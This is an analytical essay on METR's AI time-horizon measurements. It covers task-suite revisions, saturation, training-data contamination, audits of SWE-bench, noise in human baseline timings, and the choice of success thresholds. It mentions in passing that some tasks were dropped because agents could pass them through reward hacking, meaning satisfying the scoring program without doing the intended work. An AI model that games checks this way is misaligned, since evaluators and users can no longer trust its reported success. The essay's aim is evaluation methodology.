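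The best answer to the charge of circularity was that whether a new model continues the trend depends on when it solves the additional task. The method fixes how many extra passes make a doubling, but not how long AI companies take to achieve them. If the next eight passes had taken three years, the measured doubling time would have been about three years. Shash42 is right, though, that the horizon contains little information beyond the total score.

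The reader who compared the total scores also doubted that models had become three times as capable. The best score had risen by about ten percentage points in less than a year, which would look modest on an ordinary accuracy chart but looks like a tripling on METR's. A member of the team that built the suite replied that it was designed to span many orders of magnitude, and that rapid progress on mathematics contests also suggested large gains. But the team member accepted that doubling the horizon might speed up real work by only about 1.2 times. People would need to step in half as often, but each time they would have more code to understand and more complicated failures to fix.

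People also disagreed about whether length predicts success on longer tasks. Shash42 thought the relationship held mainly for the very short SWAA tasks. A reader removed those tasks and refitted the line. Average success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length, close to the original 7.2, but the share of variation explained by length (R²) fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Someone who had worked on SWAA replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers R². If every task took 47 minutes, for example, length could explain none of the differences between them. Length therefore still predicts success on the longer tasks, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so the choice of task subjects matters wherever the suite has few tasks.

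Few readers disputed the criticism that the suite has a small number of tasks. One of the original paper's authors put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of a list of reasons people read too much into horizons. Another reader defended the trend by pointing to six years of data and to similar trends in other datasets. Someone else replied that the recent trend matters most to forecasters and has the least evidence behind it. One reader's comparison of Opus 4.5's pass rates at different task lengths supports that concern. The reader judged by eye that the model was one or two months ahead of the trend, while its horizon put it about four and a half months ahead.

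### The January 2026 revision

METR had already been working on a larger suite. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and changed another 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. Of the changed tasks, 27 had new definitions, 13 had new human times and 13 had both. METR removed or rewrote tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring programs had errors, or agents could easily pass them without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

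METR retested 14 of the 33 models for which it had horizons. Some of the others were no longer available or had never been near the frontier. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The doubling times on the two suites, with 95% intervals, were as follows:

| Models included | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days (no interval given) |
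| Released since 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |

The match in the first row is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because both lines start from the same three points. METR did not retest the three earliest models, so it used their old horizons in both lines. It also found that a straight line fits the points on the new suite slightly less well than those on the old one.

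The second row compares the suites more directly, though METR fitted fewer models on the new suite. The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth because older models' horizons became shorter and newer models' became longer.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
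| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 54 on the old suite and 91 on the new one. By the formula for slope errors, the new suite gives newer models an extra doubling relative to older ones about every 21 months. Extending the trend line from Opus 4.5 puts a one-month horizon 2.3 years away on the old suite and 1.8 years away on the new one.

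METR had also moved its evaluations to different software, which could have caused some of the change. But it ran three models on both suites using the old software. Changing only the tasks lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6, left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 56, and raised o3's from 94 to 116. The growth from GPT-4o to o3 therefore nearly doubled, from a factor of 10 to a factor of 19.

The new doubling time lies within the old suite's interval, but the difference may still be more than noise. METR points out that the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it says is a natural result of adding tasks without a strict selection rule. METR considers the new suite better overall. That is plausible, since it removed faulty tasks, but a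 better suite can still measure a somewhat different kind of work.

The post *METR Time Horizons* presented the faster estimates as the update's most relevant news for people who follow AI. But METR had tested the same models before and had changed only how it measured them. The revision was evidence that earlier estimates of the pace of progress might have been too low, but it did not show that progress had just accelerated.

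### When the best models pass almost everything

The larger suite made estimates for the best models more precise at first. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But within a month METR published an interval of 6 to 98 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood around the chart as going from feverish to panicked.

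In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the new suite's pace since 2023.

These intervals are wide because of saturation. According to Cotra, who works at METR, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provided little evidence of the task length at which the model's success rate would fall well below half.

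Under the earlier approximation, each extra pass adds 1/(n(1 − p)) doublings, where n is the number of tasks per doubling and p is the success rate on the longest tasks. With seven tasks per doubling, this is 1/(7(1 − p)), which grows as models improve because p rises.

| Success rate on the longest tasks | Increase in the horizon from one more pass |
|---|---|
| Near 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 64% |
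| 90% | 169% |

If a model passed every task, the data would be consistent with any sufficiently long horizon. The lack of longer tasks also explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, with an upper end 5.5 times the estimate and a lower end less than half of it. A few more failures would lower the estimate to lengths where the suite has tasks, while a few more passes would raise it to lengths where the suite has none and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

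METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks in that suite are less than twice that long.

Saturation mainly makes the most recent part of the trend line noisier. It may also make that part too high, since most of the alternative curves METR tried gave shorter horizons for recent models. A sudden jump or pause there is therefore poor evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

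Another way to handle saturation is to add tasks that the model is assumed to fail. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* examines what OpenAI's model can do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used, and the success curve no longer fitted well. The evaluators added ten imaginary benchmarks with human completion times of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would score zero on all of them. The resulting horizon is finite but depends partly on this assumption, and it is too low if the model could do some of that work.

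### The November 2026 suite

In November 2026, METR replaced its chart with one based on a suite with much longer tasks, in the same update as its tests of judgment. Newsroom America reports that some of the added tasks are also more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months.

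This is shorter than the January suite's 131 days since 2023 but longer than its 89 days for models released since 2024. The differences don't show whether progress sped up or slowed down, because both the tasks and the models have changed.

The new result is consistent with the earlier trend line. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach a 40-hour working week in August. But this is a weak test, because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that slower or faster growth would also have been consistent with a week-long horizon by the autumn.

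Longer tasks create new problems. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in January, when METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Very long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. Cotra observes that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project can often be split into parts. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be done separately. Ordinary software projects are harder to classify. If many month-long projects are collections of shorter jobs, an agent that can manage a week's work might soon manage much longer projects by planning and dividing them. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply after a modest improvement in ability. Cotra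 doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a large project into parts that people can complete without seeing the whole may itself take months.

Nguyen and Fithian give a similar warning based on data from the 228-task suite. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to expect that difficulty will keep rising steadily with length on new, longer tasks. If difficulty levels off in some part of the new suite, the trend line will rise sharply there even if models improve at a constant rate. If difficulty rises unusually fast, progress will appear to have stalled.

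### Public tasks and training data

AI companies train models on text from the internet. If that text includes a task and its solution, the model may learn the answer, which researchers call contamination. Only models trained after a task was published can learn the answer this way, so contamination tends to inflate recent horizons more than old ones, which makes the trend line too steep.

METR keeps most of its tasks private to prevent this. In the January suite, the statements and solutions were public for one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks, or about 15% of the suite. The public versions include a request not to train on them.

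In March 2026 METR published an analysis that recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, that drop equals about three months of progress.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, pass rates rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Such a sudden improvement on public tasks could be a sign of contamination, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized information about the RE-Bench tasks.

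Another plausible explanation is that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimization tasks, such as making a program faster. The RE-Bench tasks are of this type, and the model also did very well on others like them. Because every RE-Bench task is public, removing the public tasks removes all of RE-Bench, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of publication from the effect of dropping a type of task the model does very well on. According to the analysis, the result probably illustrates how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

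These results are little evidence that contamination has changed the slope of METR's trend line at the 50% success rate. The evidence is less reassuring at 80%, because many recent models did somewhat worse on the private tasks alone.

### OpenAI's audits of public coding benchmarks

Evidence of contamination is much stronger for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The problems and their solutions were public before the benchmark was built. OpenAI released the Verified version in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and selected 500. Over six months in late 2025 and early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models' abilities.

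OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation and rejected other correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

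These flaws make progress look slower near the top of the scale. If the 82 problems were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that limit, so their scores would have flattened even if their abilities had kept improving.

Contamination has the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems required a parameter, "edit_only", that its description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. If memorized details account for all 31 successes, they raised the model's score by about six percentage points, as much as the best score had risen in six months.

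OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material over as many as 15 turns. Each model could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions word for word. OpenAI also found evidence that models trained on a problem were more likely to solve it. The audit does not show how much contamination raised each model's overall score, or how this changed over time. Older models could have been trained on the same public code, so some of the inflation may affect the whole trend line. Contamination would make the slope too steep only if newer models had been trained on more of the material or had memorized it better.

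OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

Flaws in SWE-Bench Pro made some tasks too hard and others too easy. Human reviewers found that weak tests, which can accept incomplete work, were the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while an automated review with a researcher's final check put the figure at 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may come from weak tests, and others from the model guessing or remembering what an unfair test required.

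## Measuring task difficulty in human working time

METR's time horizons depend on the human times it assigns to its tasks. If every task really took people half the assigned time, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

That error would change only the level of the trend line. The slope changes if the error differs between short and long tasks, and METR has the fewest timings for the long tasks that determine recent models' horizons. Noise in the human times probably makes measured horizons since late 2025 somewhat too long and the recent slope too steep, though other biases could have the opposite effect. Errors affect the line's smoothness less, because all models are tested on the same tasks with the same human times, so an error tends to move neighboring points together. Even exact human times would be an imperfect guide to a task's difficulty for an AI, because the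 relationship is uneven and, for some types of task, very weak.

### How METR times people

METR generally gives baseliners the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), collected details of their recruitment and pay from METR's papers. For HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, and METR found them mainly through its employees' professional network. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate times that average.

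According to Nguyen and Fithian, people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. In its note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that using the ordinary average would make human times about 25% longer. For example, the geometric mean of 30 minutes and two hours is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes.

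Ignoring failed attempts also affects the estimated task length. In the original data from Kwa and colleagues, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, while a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.4 hours. But the third person would have needed more than six hours, so the geometric mean for all three is at least 3.3 hours, or 35% longer.

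METR excluded failed attempts from its human time estimates because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. For instance, if someone misread the instructions and failed after six hours, those six hours are weak evidence of how long the task takes. METR accepts that its estimates would be longer if it counted failures as evidence of longer tasks.

METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite, either because nobody attempted the task or because too few people succeeded. It used an expert's estimate instead, or in some cases the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Collecting more timings would take a lot of work. Someone replying to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimated that the incomplete set for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to collect, and expected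 the difficulty to grow exponentially as tasks get longer.

### Contractors and maintainers

METR acknowledges that its human times are probably longer than experts would need, because the people it timed know much less about the task than professionals know about their daily work. Kwa and colleagues measured this gap on a small set of issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintain the code. The agents performed about as well as one would predict from the contractors' times, and worse than one would predict from the maintainers' times.

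A model's horizon can depend heavily on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the January suite. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster on all those tasks, its horizon in maintainer time would be between 18 and 64 minutes. At the suite's doubling time of 131 days, that difference equals 10 to 18 months of progress.

Both contractor time and maintainer time can be useful measures. A company considering giving a job to a freelancer would want the contractor's time, while one hoping to take work off an experienced engineer would want the maintainer's. But a reader who mistakes contractor time for the time of someone who knows the project will overestimate what the agents can do.

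### Witkin's critique

Witkin thinks the baselines are so bad that the whole chart is meaningless. The sample is small and drawn from METR's network, so in Witkin's view it cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone all humans. Witkin also objects to the hourly pay, because people earned more by working more slowly. Only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so most people had little chance of earning it.

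Suppose, as a rough example, that a baseliner earns $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, and that the bonus for the fastest time is $320. Working an extra hour earns another $80, so it pays unless it lowers the chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points. Apart from other uses for the time, someone who expects to lose has no financial reason to hurry, but a strong contender does. The pay scheme probably lengthened some human times, though nobody has measured by how much.

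Baseliners' motivation could matter most on the longest tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different horizon from METR's, based on where a model's success curve crosses that of METR's baseliners. This gave 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a figure the post does not take literally. The horizon fell to 35.9 minutes when the post assumed that properly motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The post concludes that METR needs better human baselines. METR's own horizon is much less sensitive to such assumptions, because it depends on where the model's curve reaches 50% and not on where two similar curves cross.

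Defenders of the chart often reply that flawed timings would change the level of the line but not its slope. Witkin disagrees, arguing that specialists might save a lot of time on long tasks but little on short ones, which can hardly get any shorter. If so, replacing METR's baseliners with specialists would shorten the time horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, and the doubling time would be longer.

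This is possible, but some evidence suggests the opposite. On SWE-bench Verified, the annotators' estimates for engineers who knew the code were too low mainly on short tasks, which made the trend steeper than METR's. But these estimates were guesses, so they do not show how much faster specialists would be.

Another piece of Witkin's evidence suggests that the slope is too shallow. Witkin quotes an appendix in which Kwa and colleagues describe watching recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A few minutes of this overhead can double the human time of a five-minute task but hardly affects an eight-hour one. The overhead therefore inflates the horizons of older models more than those of recent ones, and makes growth look slower than it was.

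Witkin is right that METR's published intervals don't include uncertainty in the human times, because METR keeps each task's human time fixed when resampling. Witkin expected this uncertainty to be enormous. Two later analyses tried to measure how much it affects the trend.

### How noisy the human times are

In March 2026 METR compared successful attempts at the same task to estimate the noise in human completion times. It found that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true human time, which is 40 minutes to six hours for a two-hour task. If the errors are independent, averaging four successful attempts should narrow that 80% range to within a factor of about 1.6.

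Experts' estimates are less accurate. Among tasks with both an advance estimate and successful timings, METR found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Barry, who has done statistical work for METR, recalled a somewhat worse figure for some of the tasks, with 60% of estimates within a factor of three of the average timing. Neither comparison can measure the accuracy of estimates for tasks that nobody completed, which is where METR depends on them.

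Random errors like these tend to inflate the times of the tasks listed as longest. Suppose that the longest tasks in a suite all take eight hours, and that the people judging them are sometimes wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Some of the tasks will be listed as four hours and others as 16, and every 16-hour listing will be an overestimate. A model that passes half of the eight-hour tasks will also seem to pass half of the 16-hour ones. By the same logic, most of the tasks listed as longest in METR's suite probably take humans less time than listed.

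Noise in the listed task lengths mixes easier and harder tasks at every length, which flattens the success curve. This has little effect on a model's 50% horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 50%, when that horizon falls in the middle of the suite's range. The strongest models' 50% horizons fall near the top of the range and come out too long. The 80% horizon usually comes out too short, because a hard task listed as a short one adds failures where the model should almost always succeed.

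### Correcting for the noise

METR first tried capping human times at eight hours, so that a task listed as 20 hours counted as eight. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15% and affected older models less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours even with the cap, which METR took as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks were not driving the results. However, a cap cannot correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed as six.

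METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the human times directly, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. METR created 200 artificial datasets at each of several noise levels, refitted the success curves, and modeled the change in the horizon as

noisier horizon / published horizon = e^(kλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the original noise, and k is how strongly the horizon responds to the added noise. Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise and gives the corrected horizon.

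For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a drop of 36%. This corresponds to a k of about 0.45, so doubling the noise would raise the published horizon by more than half on average. With roughly that much extra noise, the middle 95% of individual simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

METR therefore treats the correction as a rough guide. It thinks removing the noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer. The correction also brought the estimates from different methods closer together. When METR gave every model's success curve the same steepness, Opus 4.6 had an uncorrected horizon of only a little over eight hours, and the correction lowered it by 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes.

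Noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it makes the recent part of the trend line steeper. If the 36% correction for Opus 4.6 is right, noise raised its horizon by about two-thirds of a doubling, or just under three months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. This matters when estimating the latest pace from the last few points, but much less when estimating the trend since 2019.

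### The November 2026 reanalysis

On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler published a more complete analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, on the forum LessWrong. It accounted for failed attempts, the small number of timings per task, and the use of estimates for tasks where nobody had succeeded, and it carried the resulting uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times. ErnestScribbler also published the code, nearly all of it written by AI.

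The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A doubling time of 131 days, for example, would stay between about 118 and 144. The horizons were less stable:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Including uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | Longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3 |
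| Counting failed human attempts | 28 to 47% longer |

The first result answers part of Witkin's objection. METR's intervals are indeed too narrow, but not by much. They widen by 14%, so the added uncertainty is about half as large as the uncertainty METR already included, if the two are independent. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out when a curve is fitted to more than 200 tasks.

The second effect is so much larger because a shared error does not cancel out. The factor of 2.3 assumes that METR's baseliners as a group were faster or slower than the intended population by as much as individuals typically differ from one another. Sampling from METR's professional network could produce such an error. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 131 days, it would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

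Witkin's complaint is that hourly pay and unfamiliar code make the human times too long. Ignoring the people who gave up makes them too short, so counting failures raises the horizons. An increase of 28 to 47% would offset a modest slowdown caused by hourly pay, but it is much smaller than the 5-to-18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers.

### Stronger baseliners on harder tasks

METR's stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for it and asked METR for the data needed to check. The bias could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Baseliners also had some choice over which tasks to attempt, and the most capable may have been more willing to take on long, difficult ones.

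If this happened, the human times listed for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks. A task listed as eight hours might take a typical baseliner 16 hours. The horizons measured for recent models would then be too short, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

Suppose that one model has a measured horizon of one hour, and another, released 15 months later, has a horizon of eight hours. That is three doublings in 15 months, or one every five months. Suppose also that the one-hour tasks have accurate human times. The doubling time then depends on who timed the eight-hour tasks:

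| Baseliners on the eight-hour tasks | Corrected horizon of the later model | Doublings in 15 months | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as those on the one-hour tasks | 8 hours | 3 | 5 months |
| Twice as fast as typical baseliners | 16 hours | 4 | 3.75 months |
| Half as fast as the specialists Witkin would prefer | 4 hours | 2 | 7.5 months |

The last two rows apply errors of the same size in opposite directions. One corrects toward typical baseliners and the other toward specialists, so they could both be true at once.

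METR argues that an error that varies with task length should barely affect the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the error grew steadily to a factor of two between the shortest and longest tasks, it would add or remove only one doubling and change the doubling time by 7 or 8%. In the example above, the same error builds up over only three doublings, so it has a much greater effect.

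Errors in estimated task lengths could distort the recent trend more than the trend since 2019. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. The January 2026 revision increased this risk. METR had human timings for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the old suite, but only 5 of the 31 in the new one. The November 2026 suite also relies mostly on estimates. If those estimates are consistently too long, the newest models' horizons will be too long as well, and timing more people on short tasks will not reveal the error.

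## What counts as success, and how often it must happen

A time horizon depends on how good an agent's work must be to pass and how often the agent must pass. For its main chart, METR counts any work that satisfies a scoring program as a success and requires success half the time.

Raising the required success rate to 80% makes horizons roughly five times shorter but has little effect on the long-run doubling time. Counting only work that a software project would accept also lowers the trend line and may flatten it, though the evidence for flattening is weak. All-or-nothing scoring makes results on any one set of tasks less smooth. How reward hacking is scored can affect the line's level, slope and smoothness, because changing the rule shifts the horizons of the models that reward hack most.

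### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

The success curve from the first section, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), gives a model's horizon at any success rate. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, and the logistic function reaches 0.8 when its input is the natural logarithm of 4. Setting β(ln h − ln t) equal to ln 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 0.86, then 4^(1/β) is 5.0, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. This β uses natural logarithms and is equivalent to 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is about average on METR's tasks.

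OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a typical case. From the same attempts at the same tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 31 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 5.2 times as long as the 80% horizon, which implies a β of 0.84.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on β. If every model has the same β, the 80% line runs parallel to the 50% line on a logarithmic scale and has the same doubling time. This fits the nearly identical doubling times that Kwa and colleagues found at the two success rates.

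If β rises over time, the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every seven months for two years while β increases from 0.70 to 0.86. The gap between the horizons shrinks from a factor of 7.2 to a factor of 5, so the 80% horizon gains an extra half-doubling over the two years and doubles every 6.1 months.

In recent results, however, the gap between 50% and 80% time horizons seems to have widened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, figures in METR's March analysis (METR, 2026) imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the length of task models complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than the length they complete half the time.

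But much of the widening may come from the method. Noise in the human times tends to shorten 80% horizons and lengthen the longest 50% horizons, and other reasonable curves give Opus 4.6 a narrower gap. When METR tested how well different curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit, a version with one β for all models did best. In that version the two lines are parallel by construction, so the 80% line isn't a separate check on the doubling time.

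### Why the 80% figure is "kind of fake"

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, has called the separate 80% figure "kind of fake". The curve has only two parameters, h and β, so it cannot fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks independently, and a change at one end moves the whole curve.

A model's 80% horizon can fall even when the model does at least as well on every task. The invented model from the first section passed 75% of its attempts at a 15-minute task, 50% at a one-hour task and 25% at a four-hour task, which gave it a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes. If a new version passes 50% of its attempts at the four-hour task and does as well as before on the other two, refitting the curve gives a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours and an 80% horizon of about four minutes.

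Kwa would prefer to fit a more flexible curve when a task suite is large enough, but METR's suite had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. The 80% horizon was originally a check on the main result.

One critic thinks the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then refer either to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random from that length, which might be unusually hard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes for the average task and 0.8 minutes for the random one, compared with the 15 minutes METR had published.

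A METR researcher replied that METR's curve already includes the hard tasks of each length, so its result should be close to the horizon for a random task. The critic then withdrew the claim that METR calculates the average-task horizon. Barry, the statistician who has worked with METR, also used the random-task definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. Barry suspects that the critic's model counts errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make the horizons too short.

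The exact 80% horizon is therefore quite uncertain, and the disagreement is mainly about its level. Assuming exponential growth, the critic forecasts that the 80% horizon will reach one month in either February 2029 or October 2030, depending on the definition used.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

People often need agents to be more reliable than 80%. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly and hard to detect. But METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

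The curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would put its 99% horizon at about 40 seconds. METR's original suite had no tasks between 30 seconds and one minute, so that estimate would depend almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

Kwa estimates that a proper measurement would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Simple probability gives a similar number. A model that fails 1% of tasks still has a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so a perfect record on 300 tasks only just supports a claim of 99% reliability.

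The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of broken scoring programs, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. OpenAI found faults in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. That similarity is evidence that β has been fairly stable over the long run, but it is much weaker evidence about the top of the curve, where rare mistakes on easy tasks matter most.

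### One success in several attempts, or success every time

METR now runs each model six times on each task and averages the results. The average doesn't show how consistent the model is. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, never passed another third, and sometimes passed the rest.

An evaluator could instead count a task as solved if any of k attempts passes, a measure often written pass@k, or only if all k pass. The table compares these rules over six attempts for GPT-5 and for a hypothetical model that has a 50% chance of passing on each attempt at any task. The GPT-5 figures are based on an assumed 50% chance of passing on each attempt at the tasks it sometimes passed.

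| Model | Average of six attempts | At least one pass in six | Six passes in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's pattern | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 98% | 2% |

The two models have the same 50% horizon, but a user who can run the agent repeatedly would get much more from the second one. For GPT-5, if the steepness of the curve stayed at 0.6 per doubling, counting a task as a success when at least one of six attempts succeeds would roughly double the horizon, and requiring all six to succeed would roughly halve it.

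The appropriate rule depends on the work. One success is enough when the user can easily recognize it, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. An agent that changes a company's records without supervision has to succeed every time.

A task can count as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in six attempts, or only if it succeeds every time. If consistency stays the same from one generation of models to the next, this choice changes only the level of the trend line. If newer models are more consistent, the gap between the two rules narrows, so the line for success every time climbs faster.

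### Steady gains and sudden jumps

Most of METR's tasks are all-or-nothing. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time.

The next table shows an imaginary agent whose error rate per step halves every year. The last column gives the length, in steps, of a task the agent would complete half the time.

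| Year | Steps done correctly | 20-step tasks completed | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 1 | 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 60% | 27 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 78% | 55 |

The same steady improvement produces a differently shaped trend line under each of three measures. Partial credit for each correct step makes progress appear to slow. All-or-nothing scores on 20-step tasks start near zero, rise quickly and then level off. The horizon doubles about once a year, so it forms a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

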